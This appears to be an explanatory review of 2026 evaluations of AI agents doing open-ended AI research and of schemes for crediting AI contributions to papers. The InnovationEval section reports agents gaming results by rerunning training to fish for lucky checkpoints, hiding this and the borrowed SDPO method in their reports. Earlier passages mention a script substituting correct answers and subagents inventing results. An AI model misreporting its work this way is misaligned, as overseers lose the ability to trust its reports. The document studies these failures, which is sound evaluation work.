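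The Gemini models also judged only the text, and the same project found serious problems with that kind of review. One laboratory started a journal with AI referees. Referees who read only the text found the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts, but they raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, which disclosed the limitation. The journal's agent editor read the code of three submissions and found mismatches between the code and the claims in all three. In one, a script had replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. A guest editor later turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into programs and ran them on the data. About half of the major criticisms overturned the paper's main conclusion.

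The agents were less reliable at interpreting results. In 68% of 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, they treated this as proof that no effect existed. Yet the Gemini models had rated the agents' claims as better matched to the evidence than those in the human papers. Perhaps people overstate their findings even more often, or perhaps the agents' careful wording raised the ratings.

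Ahmad and colleagues found a much larger difference in novelty within one subject, continual learning, which is the problem of teaching a model new tasks without making it lose old skills. They compared 125 agent studies with 166 papers accepted by major conferences. Of the human papers, 90% introduced something new, such as a method, a phenomenon or a way of measuring, compared with 20% of the agent studies. A fix that beat the strongest existing method appeared in 76% of the human papers and 11% of the agent studies. Most of the agents diagnosed a problem in a test they had built themselves and proposed no remedy.

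The comparison favours people, because conferences had already removed the weaker human papers and tend to prefer new methods. The agents had different incentives, since their community gave negative results as much credit as positive ones. These differences probably explain part of the 70-percentage-point gap, but it seems too large for them to explain all of it. Even where agents and people asked the same question, only the people turned the answer into a method or benchmark that others could use.

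The lack of novelty may also be partly due to how people organise the agents. In controlled trials, agents that could see one another's scores converged on an early leader's approach instead of exploring other directions. A laboratory could hide the scores to test whether the same models produce a wider range of ideas.

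## What happens when agents are given only a research question?

A question-only test withholds the known answer, so the agent has to come up with an idea as well as carry it out. In the 2026 tests, the stronger agents usually produced working experiments and a complete write-up, but their results seldom came close to what people had achieved on the same question.

The test fails if the agent can look up or remember the answer, because the evaluator would mistake a retrieved answer for the agent's own idea. Evaluators can avoid this by using unpublished research. Otherwise, they can choose a paper that appeared after the model's training data ended and block the agent's internet access, but that test won't work for newer models trained on the paper.

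Checking whether a model knows a paper is hard, and asking the model is unreliable. The LessWrong post *can frontier models autocomplete safety research* describes another check, in which the model is given only a paper's title and has to guess the authors' surnames. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 had reported remembering one of the test papers, but in four attempts neither could name any of its six authors. The check can detect a model that knows a paper well, but it may miss one that learned the method from someone else's summary.

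### The shadow evaluations

In what they call a shadow evaluation, Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to the 2026 NeurIPS conference. The researchers who wrote the papers graded the agents' answers as they would grade a conference submission.

One paper studied the "personas" of language models, which are stable patterns of behaviour such as being cheerful or cautious. The research question was whether researchers can describe personas as positions in a space of traits and control them by changing the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. The other paper concerned TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data, such as medical or financial records. The model's accuracy can drop without warning when new data differ from the examples it works from. The agent had to design an alarm that goes off when accuracy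 falls but not when the data change harmlessly.

Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question inside OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold. It had six days, $3,000 of model credits, further credits for GPUs, a virtual computer and access to the web. It could hand tasks to subagents, including one that reviewed the finished paper without seeing anything else. People intervened three times: to repair a bug in OpenClaw, to extend the deadline from five days to six, and to ask for a more readable draft.

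The agents searched the literature, repaired rented GPU machines that kept crashing, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Nine of the eleven collaborators who made predictions beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix.

The papers themselves were poor. On a scale from 1 to 6, the personas paper received an overall score of 2 and the TabPFN paper a 1. The personas paper scored highest on originality, with 3 out of 4.

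For the personas question, the agent picked five traits by hand: formal, cheerful, verbose, cautious and technical. It trained a model on text typical of a trait, then measured the trait mainly by counting words from a list. A model that had only picked up the vocabulary would do well on this measure, which the reviewer, David Africa, called potentially circular. The other agent tried several signals from inside TabPFN, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could. Its reviewer, Viet Nguyen, knew from experience that those signals fail, but called the general conclusion "a huge leap". The alarm the agent recommended instead was close to already published methods. It scored 0.76 on artificial data and 0.60 on real data at telling harmful changes from harmless ones, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

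From the logs, Kirgis and colleagues identified five failure modes:

| Failure mode | Example |
|---|---|
| Poor judgement of what counts as publishable | The agents relied on small, artificial or hand-picked datasets and presented weak negative results as findings |
| Uncreative responses to flaws in the design | When reviews attacked the design, the agents added caveats or narrowed their claims |
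| Ineffective backtracking | The TabPFN agent rejected six approaches in 14 hours and never changed direction in the more than 100 hours left |
| Poor awareness of resources | The personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration and stopped after five; both agents left more than half their model credits unspent |
| Instruction drift | Both papers exceeded the page limit, and one agent never used the paid review it had been told to get |

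Both reviewers thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and resembled their own early approaches. But the agents misjudged how much evidence should lead them to abandon an idea, and what their negative results showed. These are mostly failures of research judgement. The agents' uncreative responses to criticism are also partly a failure of conception, because replacing a broken design takes a new idea. The study's coauthors disagreed about whether to call the underlying problem a lack of creativity, poor judgement or an inability to let go of a first belief.

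The resemblance between the first hypotheses is also less impressive than it sounds, because the questions had directed the agents towards certain answers. The TabPFN question listed four features of such models that an alarm might exploit, and added that one that ignored them was missing useful information. The personas question specified changes to the weights and ruled out the main alternative. The people who wrote the questions had tried not to hint at promising paths, but people who have spent months on a problem struggle to describe it without revealing how they think about it. Evaluators could measure the effect of the wording by giving other agents a one-sentence version of each question.

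The agents had good criticism but made little use of it. The reviewing subagent never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human reviewers raised later, including the hand-picked traits. But it listed the serious problems alongside many minor ones, and the agent treated them all as about equally important. One outside reviewing tool did recommend accepting early drafts, and both agents cited that verdict in their final reports.

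This suggests that models may be better at recognising weak research than at fixing it. However, both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have seemed just as good at recognising them.

### A second model and the risk of biased graders

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold, in case the first scaffold had been holding the model back. Sol also ran experiments that were too small and contributed nothing new, though it did better than Opus in finding a real dataset in which the data had shifted. It also managed its budget badly, but in the opposite way from Opus. It spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, and had only a few hundred dollars left when it started writing the paper.

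The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers, and each had already answered the question in their own way. Africa's review says that the agent's work "misses the point of our paper", an aside Africa would have left out of a real review. An ordinary reviewer would have had no such paper to compare it with. Both reviewers were also coauthors of the evaluation. In an accompanying essay, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) acknowledge that they are known for their position that self-improving AI will not imminently lead to runaway progress, and that this could affect their research.

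Bias probably does not account for the rejections. Most of the objections are specific enough for other experts to check, and the AI reviewers, which had not written competing papers, made several of them too. Bias could more easily have lowered a score from 3 to 2. Nobody knows how a capable researcher would score under the same conditions as the agents, since the authors had spent months on their papers and used far more computing. A useful test would have other researchers spend six days on the same question and the authors grade all the answers without knowing which came from people.

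More time alone would probably not have helped the agents, since they stopped before using all their resources. Being required to submit a paper may have hurt them, because they had no way to report that they had found nothing worth publishing. But that requirement doesn't explain why they settled on negative results so early. The study also covered only two questions, which is too few to show how often agents would fail on other topics.

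### InnovationEval

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, a test from the research group Epoch AI in which an agent has to invent a method of post-training, the further training a model receives after it has learned from large amounts of text. The human comparison was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a 2026 method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The SDPO paper was too recent to be in the models' training data.

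Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were each given 3,000 GPU-hours, without internet access, and asked to beat a strong existing method. They had to think of a technique, write the code, run the training and analyse the results, repeating this until they succeeded or gave up. Unlike the shadow evaluations, this test has a numerical target, so the grading does not depend on anyone's opinion of the paper.

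Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. On a generous reading, Sol's achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but its training took significantly longer, and the existing method might also have done better with more time. When Owen and Bye compared scores at similar training times and counted only the parts of Sol's method that the task allowed, the figure fell to 15%. Even this gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods that Sol had access to.

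Both agents also described their work misleadingly. When they made little progress, they repeated almost identical training runs and benefited from random variation. As an invented example, suppose a method has no effect and its score varies between runs with a standard deviation of one point. The best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average, which looks like progress to anyone who sees only that run. The agents' notes show that both understood this. Fable 5 wrote that its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved copies of the model that happened to score well. Its final report mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some measurements, and Sol's did not mention them.

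The reports also exaggerated the ideas' value. They described the new mechanisms at length, although these did little, and barely mentioned the existing methods on which the agents had based them. Hardly any sentence was false, but a reader would still have believed that the agent had invented something useful, and Owen and Bye had to check every result themselves. Without the logs, an agent's own account of an idea's novelty is therefore almost useless for establishing who or what conceived it.

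Kirgis and colleagues found no comparable deception in the shadow evaluations. Their agents began with attractive claims but dropped them when the evidence contradicted them. For example, the personas agent overturned its own headline result by testing a rival method with an equal training budget. Subagents invented or misreported results in five cases, but the main agent had been instructed to double-check them and caught each one. The contrast may come from the agents' goals, since repeating runs can raise a score but caveats do more to satisfy a critical reviewer. The models also differed, which could be another explanation, and confirming either one would take more than a handful of runs.

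Several newer models, whose training data probably included the SDPO paper, then attempted InnovationEval. GPT-6 Astra scored highest with a method derived from a partial copy of SDPO. It never mentioned SDPO when describing its method, but the logs recorded it searching the starting code for that name. Without them, its result could have passed for a discovery. Fable 5.1 also tried to build SDPO from memory and gave up after several failed experiments. In a separate run, Owen and Bye gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of these attempts matched the original result.

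### The conception and execution shortfalls

Running the same task with and without the idea allows an evaluator to divide an agent's distance from the human result into two parts:

conception shortfall = score with the idea supplied − score without it

execution shortfall = original score − score with the idea supplied

Adding them gives the whole distance between the human result and the agent working alone. The calculation requires the same model, the same budget and the same scoring in both runs. The tests of GPU kernels and of the older NanoGPT speedruns nearly meet these conditions, and InnovationEval does so in part:

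| Task and model | Without the idea | With the idea | Human original | Conception shortfall | Execution shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speedrun, o3-mini (% of the speed-up) | 20 | 46 | 100 | 26 | 54 |
| GPU kernels, Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.38 | 2.31 | 2.33 | 0.93 | 0.02 |
| GPU kernels, GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.31 | 2.01 | 2.33 | 0.70 | 0.32 |
| GPU kernels, Kimi K3 | 1.16 | 1.38 | 2.33 | 0.22 | 0.95 |
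| GPU kernels, GPT-6 Astra | 2.68 | 3.33 | 2.33 | 0.65 | −1.00 |
| InnovationEval, Claude Fable 5 (% of SDPO's gain) | About 0 | Below 100 | 100 | Below 100 | Above 0 |

(The o3-mini figures are the best scores at each level of help.)

Fable 5's result on InnovationEval shows only that some of its shortfall is in execution, since it fell short even when given the paper. If, hypothetically, it had reached 60% of SDPO's gain with the paper, its conception shortfall would be 60 points and its execution shortfall 40. Sol was 85 points short of SDPO after the adjustment for training time, but those points cannot be divided between conception and execution because the run with the paper used Fable 5. Astra's run cannot replace a run in which the idea was supplied, because nobody knows how much of the paper Astra remembered.

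A model can have a small conception shortfall without having good ideas. Kimi K3 has the smallest shortfall among the kernel results because it could do little with the expert's design. If a skilled engineer had carried out both Kimi's ideas and the expert's, the difference might have been much larger. Because the value of an idea depends on who executes it, the conception shortfall measures how much a particular agent would gain from a better idea, which is useful to someone deciding whether to supply one.

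The results also depend on how much detail the supplied idea contains. A full paper includes much of the detailed design, so supplying one overstates the conception shortfall and understates the execution shortfall. Supplying only a sentence has the opposite effect. Running both versions and reporting the range would be best.

Separating conception from execution doesn't measure research judgement on its own. Choosing among ideas counts towards conception, because an agent given the answer no longer has to choose. Giving up on an idea too soon can count towards either conception or execution. Fable 5.1 knew about SDPO but abandoned it, which would count as an execution shortfall. Yet the mistake was one of judgement, because the agent gave more weight to a few failed experiments than to a published result.

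The same calculation isn't possible for the shadow evaluations, because no agent received the authors' answer. Their scores are also ordinal ratings from a review form, so the difference between a 1 and a 2 may not equal the difference between a 4 and a 5.

### Attempts that succeed once

An agent's result on a single question may depend heavily on luck, and testing only two questions or one training method cannot show how much. Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) tested this in *ResearchGym* by repeating every task three times. They took five award-winning papers from 2025 conferences and removed the new method from each paper's program, leaving the data, the older methods and the scoring code. The agent had to invent a method that beat the older ones. The topics included learning from a stream of new tasks and explaining predictions about data that change over time.

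Garikaparthi and colleagues put the missing method back into each program and confirmed that the program roughly reproduced the published scores, so a broken test could not explain an agent's failure. They also had another agent inspect the logs for cheating, such as changes to the scoring code.

GPT-5 beat the older methods in only one of 15 runs, by 11.5%. In that run, it also outperformed the method from the original paper, which the conference had singled out for recognition. A developer who published only that run could truthfully report that the agent had surpassed leading human work. Claude Code and Codex with models from late 2025 were similarly unreliable.

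Each paper's evaluation consisted of several smaller tests, 39 across all the papers, and GPT-5 produced valid results for an average of only 26.5% of them. A weak idea would have lowered the scores but still produced them, so much of the trouble was in execution and planning. Garikaparthi and colleagues describe impatience, poor use of time, overconfidence in weak hypotheses, and difficulty managing several experiments at once. The agents had a day at most and $10 to $20 of model credits, far less than in the shadow evaluations. Their scores stopped improving after about nine hours, so a longer deadline might not have helped much.

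*Beyond Final Scores* (2026) tries to locate such problems by scoring the steps as well as the result. It covers seven models on 36 long tasks, with separate measures for how an agent frames a solution, executes it, and responds to feedback. Framing is close to conception, and the response to feedback overlaps with research judgement. Agents with similar final scores often had different weaknesses, so a developer would need to fix different things in each. For example, one agent may start with a poor plan and improve it steadily, while another starts well and then ignores its results.

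The evaluation also tested whether agents learn from earlier work. Experience from previous attempts sometimes helped and sometimes misled them. The best solutions mostly adapted or combined known techniques, and new methods were rare. These measures are consistent because they apply fixed rules to the record of a run, but such rules can detect a change of plan more easily than they can judge whether it was wise.

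The models of late 2026 still have some of these weaknesses. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which may be one reason their write-ups oversell.

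### Speedruns with and without the human records

The company Prime Intellect ran agents on a version of the NanoGPT speedrun in which the goal is to use the fewest training steps rather than the least time. Contestants may change only the optimiser, which is the rule for adjusting the model during training, and a few related settings.

In the first experiment, reported in Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), the agents could read the human contestants' submissions. Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5.5 did about 10,000 training runs over two weeks. Claude Code reached the target in 2,930 steps, beating the human record of 2,990. But its winning program relied on Contra-Muon, a human contestant's variation on the Muon optimiser. Claude Code found Contra-Muon only because people restarted it after it had stopped working, and it then fetched the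 latest submissions.

At one stage, Prime Intellect required every idea to pass a novelty check. The agents filled their notes with proposals but could not make any of them work. This is some evidence that they lacked good original ideas, but they may also have tested them badly. When they tried a new optimiser, they did not always readjust basic settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model. A good optimiser can look useless at the wrong learning rate, and Prime Intellect doubted that the agents were right to reject every idea they did.

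Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* (August 2026) describes a larger experiment in which agents had no access to human records or the internet. Eighteen models made 153 attempts, some lasting more than a week. They started from a program that needed 3,290 steps, with no information about better programs except that one existed. The best human entry by then reportedly needed 2,600. To set a record, an agent had to train its program eight times with random starting conditions that it could not choose, and the average had to beat the target by a margin. That rule makes it very hard to succeed by searching for a lucky run, as the agents in InnovationEval had done.

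| Model | Best result (steps) | Share of the gap to the human record closed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2,726 | 81.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2,920 | 53.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 2,930 | 52.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,042 | 35.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 8.1% |

In the first experiment, GPT-5.5 could read the human submissions and reached 2,950 steps. Without them, its best result was 3,234. Some of this 284-step gap must be due to the ideas it could no longer borrow. But in the first experiment it also had far more compute, inherited results from Claude Code, and received corrections from people, so the gap is not a clean measure of its weakness at conception.

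According to Prime Intellect, nearly all the models found the same winning ideas but tested them differently. Weaker agents dropped an idea after one unlucky run or took a crash in their own code as evidence against it. Grok 4.5 twice discarded a useful technique this way. Stronger agents repeated experiments with borderline results, removed components that had stopped helping, and returned to rejected ideas after the rest of the program had changed. Fable 5 tried pairs of changes that were harmful separately and found some that helped together.

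If the ideas were so similar, most of the difference between 8.1% and 81.7% comes from execution and research judgement. Chance plays a smaller part. Two attempts by the same model ended up about 54 steps apart after a day, or roughly 8% of the gap to the human record. A difference that size could reverse the order of neighbouring models in the table, but it is too small to explain Fable 5's lead over GPT-5.5.

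None of the attempts produced a fundamentally new method. The successful components all resembled published techniques, which the models could have remembered without the internet. So withholding the contest's records removed the specific answer, but the models could still have known most of the techniques behind it. Prime Intellect could not tell whether the lack of invention reflects a limit of the models or the nature of the contest, which rewards many small, reliable gains. METR rated about a third of the later records in the timed version as inventions, so people do invent things under similar pressure. But those contestants chose when to take part and had months to think.

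Work that can be clearly scored, such as making existing systems faster, may need few inventions. Kapoor and Narayanan expect agents to speed up that kind of work considerably but doubt that the speedup would lead to explosive progress across the field. They say they don't know whether open-ended research of the kind they tested is essential to such progress.

### Why is engineering solved in one study and execution a bottleneck in another?

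Kirgis and colleagues concluded that agents can do all the engineering that research requires, whereas Owen and Bye concluded that carrying out ideas remains a bottleneck. Much of the disagreement comes from what each study counted as success. The shadow evaluations counted the engineering as successful if the machines worked, the experiments finished and the agent produced a paper. In InnovationEval, an agent that knew the method also had to make it perform as well as it had for its inventors.

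An agent can complete the engineering without properly testing the researcher's idea. In the tomato project, it might train all ten models without a crash but cut out the leaves so roughly that the altered photographs are useless. The idea would then look wrong.

Execution in the broader sense includes detailed design and analysis, and the shadow evaluations found serious faults there too. The small datasets, the circular word count and the generalization from a few failed signals to all possible signals would have spoiled even an excellent idea, though they are not engineering errors. The results are therefore compatible with a large shortfall in execution that nobody could see, because no agent had the right idea to execute.

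The tasks also put different demands on the agents. A paper graded with a review form has no target number to reach, and it can score badly for many reasons at once. A new training method either improves the model or does not, but one wrong setting may hide the improvement. An agent that sees no improvement therefore has to decide whether the idea or its own work is at fault. Fable 5.1 seems to have misjudged this with SDPO. The weaker speedrun agents made the same mistake with their crashes, and the shadow agents probably did with some of their first hypotheses.

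Repeating the shadow evaluations with the idea supplied would help to separate these explanations. Kirgis and colleagues could give a new agent a one-page description of the authors' method, keep the six-day limit and $3,000 budget, and ask the same people to grade the paper. If the agent still tested the method on only a few invented examples, a better idea would not have been enough to fix the original papers.

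## How can credit for a finished piece of research be divided between people and AI?

Once a paper is finished, nobody can easily rerun the project with the idea supplied or withheld, so credit has to rest on an account of who did what. A percentage would rarely mean much because contributions often depend on one another, as Tian and Narayanan (2026) point out in *From Formulation to Articulation*. A person may simplify a problem so that an AI system can prove an intermediate result, and that result may make the rest of a human proof possible. The theorem needs both contributions, so each side could claim all of the credit. Journals use lists of roles instead of percentages.

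### The 14 CRediT roles

Hundreds of journals use the Contributor Roles Taxonomy, or CRediT, to state what each person did. Hosseini, Kerridge and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing, Understanding and Adoption of the Contributor Roles Taxonomy (CRediT)*, report that 22.5% of the papers with available full text in one large database used it in 2024. The definitions in NISO's *CRediT role descriptors*, from the standards organisation that hosts the list, were not written with conception and execution in mind, but most of the roles fit one or the other:

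| CRediT roles | Kind of contribution | In the tomato project |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptualization | Conception, and judgement about which problem to choose | Choosing the problem; suspecting the soil |
| Methodology | Mixed | Thinking of the leaf-pasting remedy; planning the comparison of ten models |
| Software, Data curation, Investigation, Visualization, Writing – original draft | Execution | Writing the code, preparing the photographs, training the models |
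| Formal analysis, Validation, Writing – review & editing | Execution, with some judgement | Comparing the farms and checking the result |
| Supervision | Mostly judgement | Advising on what the fourth farm showed |
| Funding acquisition, Resources, Project administration | Neither | Paying for the computers |

The Conceptualization role comes closest to conception, but it covers both ideas and overall research goals. Hosseini and colleagues list both identifying problems that deserve research and developing hypotheses as example tasks for it. Someone who only wanted the tomato program to work on new farms would therefore get credit for the same role as the person who suspected the soil. No role specifically covers deciding what the evidence shows, although the examples for Supervision include helping a team interpret its results.

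Authors also give ticks generously. *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work* (Bianchini and Coroama, 2026) examines the CRediT statements of 117,211 papers in the journal PLOS ONE. In 2018 and 2019, before ChatGPT, the average paper credited 4.07 people, or about two thirds of the team, with Conceptualization or Methodology. Four people are unlikely to have formed the key idea of a typical paper. A tick doesn't distinguish the person who had the idea from someone who made a useful remark in a meeting, and co-authors may negotiate over who gets a tick.

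The committee that maintains CRediT accepts that the growth of AI is a reason to update the 2015 list. But researchers disagree about what to change, and according to Hosseini and colleagues, the committee lacks the resources to revise it. Others have proposed their own extensions.

### GAIDeT and CRediT-AIR

*GAIDeT (Generative AI Delegation Taxonomy)* (Suchikova, Tsybuliak and colleagues, 2025) proposes a list of tasks that researchers may hand over to AI. Authors tick the tasks they delegated, name the tool and accept responsibility for the result. The online *GAIDeT Declaration Generator* has eight headings, including conceptualization, methodology, writing and supervision. A sample declaration in Pinter and Suchikova's *Taxonomy of Delegation* (2025) lists code generation, data analysis and translation as delegated "under full human oversight". Suchikova argues that tasks are a better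 basis for declarations than tools, because tools keep changing and editors can compare tasks across manuscripts.

A GAIDeT tick has the same weakness as a CRediT tick when used to trace an idea. A researcher who asked a model for ten hypotheses and rejected them all would tick the same box as one whose whole paper rests on the model's first answer. Delegation also implies that somebody asked for the contribution, but a model can offer ideas unasked. For example, the tomato researcher might ask an agent only to fix a bug and also receive the hypothesis that the errors seem to follow the colour of the soil.

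CRediT-AIR, which Bianchini and Coroama put forward as a tentative proposal in November 2026, keeps the 14 roles and the ticks for people. For each role it adds the name of the AI tool and a grade for how much the AI did and how independently:

| Grade | AI involvement in the role |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 1 | Occasional suggestions or minor help |
| 2 | Support with specific parts |
| 3 | A substantial contribution, with extensive human involvement |
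| 4 | Much of the activity, with active human involvement |
| 5 | Nearly all of it, with little human intervention |

Bianchini and Coroama graded their own paper this way. They gave AI a 2 for Conceptualization and for Methodology, a 3 for the first draft, and the highest grades for software, data curation and visualization.

These grades work well for execution, where the amount of work is a reasonable guide to the size of the contribution, but less well for conception, where a decisive idea can take up one sentence. If the tomato researcher had spent a month on wrong guesses before a model suggested the soil in a single line, "occasional suggestions" would be an accurate description, and the AI would get a 1 for conception even though everything else depended on its idea.

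The same table also leaves out a person. In their acknowledgements, Bianchini and Coroama thank Henry Sauermann for suggesting that they use CRediT data to study AI's effect on scientific teams, and write that the research originated from this idea. Sauermann is not an author, and the table has columns only for the two authors and AI. CRediT allows roles for non-authors, so the table could have included a column for him.

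Another proposal, in *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (2026), gives hypothesis suggestion its own category, apart from experimental design and data analysis. This would at least stop authors from merging the choice of a topic with the idea that answers the question. The proposal also requires a named person to take responsibility for verifying each AI contribution.

### The scheme from information theory

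Tian and Narayanan propose a more detailed scheme for information theory, the mathematics of communication and data compression. It has five scales:

| Scale | Levels |
|---|---|
| F: formulating the problem | 0: people set it; 1: AI changes it substantially; 2: AI originates it |
| S: finding the solution | 0: a direct prompt; 1: a long exchange with people; 2: an automated search or team of agents |
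| A: checking the reasoning | 0: nobody checked it completely; 1: the authors did; 2: an independent expert did; 3: a proof-checking program did |
| N: checking the calculations | 0: the proof needs none; 1: ordinary numerical evidence; 2: a rigorous certificate; 3: a certificate that others reproduced or a program verified |
| T: explaining the result | 0: AI wrote the account; 1: authors revised an AI draft; 2: people led the writing |

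Tian and Narayanan grade each substantial component of a paper where they can, such as a single construction or intermediate result. Their example is a paper by Mahdavifar and Beirami on how much one bit computed from a string of data can reveal about a noisy copy of that string. AI systems proved the main theorem under general direction. For an extension to several bits, Mahdavifar and Beirami chose the constructions and interpreted the evidence themselves, so any single label for the paper would be wrong about one of the two parts.

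Another strength of the scheme is that it separates the origin of an argument from its verification. When authors check an AI system's proof, they make it more trustworthy, but the proof still came from the AI.

Tian and Narayanan applied the scales to 24 results and found that people had set the problem in every case. In 11 cases, they could not assign a level on the solution scale because the public account was too vague to show whether the result came from a short prompt, a long collaboration or an automated search.

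Even a complete set of grades would not identify who had the key idea. A long exchange gets an S-1 whether the person supplied every insight and the model worked out the details, or the other way round. Tian and Narayanan acknowledge that they are describing how people and AI worked together, not assigning credit. For assigning credit, their advice to describe in words which components AI supplied is more useful than the grades.

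### Two mathematics cases

In November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a paper on minimum spanning trees. A minimum spanning tree is a set of links that connects every point in a network while keeping a total, such as the length of cable needed to join a group of towns, as small as possible. Their algorithm finds one in time proportional to the size of the network without making random choices, which solved a problem that had been open for decades. According to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), they wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI" (GPT-6.2 Astra) "with minimal human intellectual intervention", and that their own part was to verify, simplify and clarify.

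In the other, much larger case, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model in October 2026, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) reports that people had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch.

The table shows roughly how each scheme would describe the two cases. Tian and Narayanan graded two of OpenAI's manuscripts themselves. The other entries come from applying the schemes' definitions to the public accounts.

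| Scheme | Spanning-tree paper | OpenAI's manuscripts |
|---|---|---|
| CRediT | The authors get Validation and Writing, and perhaps Conceptualization; the model gets nothing | OpenAI's staff get Resources, and perhaps Conceptualization for choosing the problems; the model gets nothing |
| GAIDeT | The authors delegated finding the solution and oversaw the result | OpenAI's staff delegated nearly everything; the degree of oversight is unclear |
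| CRediT-AIR | 4 or 5 for Conceptualization, less for Validation and Writing | 4 or 5 for most research and writing roles |
| Information theory | F-0, A-1, and T-1 or T-2; S unclear | F-0 and T-0; A-3 for one of the two manuscripts, no A level for the other; S unclear |

In all three schemes that cover AI, the cases differ in how much people did after the model found a solution. The schemes are less clear about how to credit the idea. CRediT-AIR has one row for both the choice of problem and the idea that solved it. In both cases people chose the problem and a model found the solution, so a 5 for Conceptualization would hide the human choice and a 3 would understate what the model did. The information-theory scheme separates the problem from the solution, but its solution scale has no level for "the model had the main idea", and a single prompt has no clear place on that scale. Tian and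 Narayanan would call a single prompt direct prompting if the model simply answered, and an automated workflow if the prompt started a team of agents.

Unlike METR's depth scale, none of the schemes grades how original the idea was. For the spanning-tree paper, the authors' sentence about the main ideas is more informative than all the ticks and grades.

Simplifying a proof can require new ideas, as it did for *Polynomial Lower Bounds for Steiner Shortcuts via Test Functions* (2026), a paper about adding shortcuts to networks. According to the paper's disclosure, GPT-6 Astra refuted a conjecture after very little interaction, but its proof was complicated and contained no clear general technique. Over many rounds of simplification, mostly in discussions among themselves, the authors developed a general framework that gave a short proof. They then gave the framework to Astra, which found the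 particular functions needed for a stronger result.

The model conceived the refutation and the authors conceived the framework, although someone summarising the project in a sentence might say the authors had "simplified" the proof. *Flows in High Degree Places* (2026) involved a smaller change of this kind. Claude Opus 5.5 discovered the first version of the algorithm, and its authors simplified one part and replaced another with a different technique. Khanna, Putterman and Song may have done either kind of simplifying.

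### Which uses do researchers expect others to disclose?

In *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026) asked 109 computer scientists to rate how necessary it is to disclose the use of AI for each of 21 research tasks, from 1 (nobody needs to mention it) to 5 (disclosure is always necessary). The average rating across all tasks was 2.95.

The idea-generation phase averaged only 2.86, which surprised Mohapatra and Pruthi because researchers value new ideas so highly. But that phase combines very different tasks. Proposing new hypotheses scored 3.54, the third-highest of the 21 tasks, while finding relevant literature scored 2.46. Discovering topics or gaps in earlier research ranked sixteenth. Respondents apparently cared much more about where a hypothesis came from than about who had found the topic.

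Ratings also depended on how much the person had contributed. Compared with the same task with no description of human involvement, ratings rose by an average of 0.49 points when AI provided most of the initiative and the person checked its output only loosely. They fell by 0.44 points when the person did most of the work and checked the output closely.

Mohapatra and Pruthi then examined 13,867 disclosure statements from two conferences, ICLR 2026 and EMNLP 2025. At ICLR, 64% of submissions had a statement. Of those statements, 96.5% mentioned editing the text and 16.1% mentioned code. The respondents had considered text editing among the uses least in need of disclosure. While 71% of the respondents wanted authors to accept responsibility for the AI-assisted work, only 23% of the ICLR statements and 2% of the EMNLP statements did so.

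A statement that the language model had no part in forming the ideas appeared word for word in 95 ICLR submissions, and the repetition was not due to the papers sharing authors. The statement may be true of many of these papers, but because unrelated teams copied it, it is very weak evidence about any one of them.

The survey's respondents volunteered, so people with strong opinions about disclosure were probably overrepresented. The conference papers date from 2025, when AI may have supplied fewer main ideas than it does now. The audit cannot show whether authors rarely used AI for hypotheses or rarely admitted it.

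Mohapatra and Pruthi recommend that conferences require disclosure for the three tasks that scored at least 3.5: generating artificial data, developing theories and proposing hypotheses. At the time of their study, 35 of 65 leading computer science conferences had a disclosure policy. The policies of the field's four main societies had barely changed since 2023, and none specified which details a disclosure statement should contain.

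### Can prompts and logs replace self-reports?

A self-report is most believable when it goes against the interests of the people making it. Khanna, Putterman and Song gave up credit for the main ideas in an important result, and they had little obvious reason to exaggerate the model's part. OpenAI, by contrast, benefits if people believe its model needed almost no help. A researcher applying for jobs may have the opposite incentive, and may describe a model's hypothesis as help with "brainstorming".

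Software that detects AI-written text can't settle how to divide credit. Bianchini and Coroama tried two detection methods, which often flagged papers from before the launch of language models. Even an accurate detector would only show who wrote the sentences, since a person can write up a model's idea in their own words.

Logs are better evidence because they can reveal things that neither the authors nor the model mentioned. In InnovationEval, for instance, the logs showed GPT-6 Astra searching for the name of a method that it left out of its description. Logs can also reveal faults that aren't visible in the finished paper, such as an AI system running experiments before anyone had agreed on their design. But a complete log may run to thousands of pages. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* describes how to turn the log into a short report about the points where the research changed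 direction. Each entry quotes the decisive passage, then lists the person's and the AI's contributions in separate columns.

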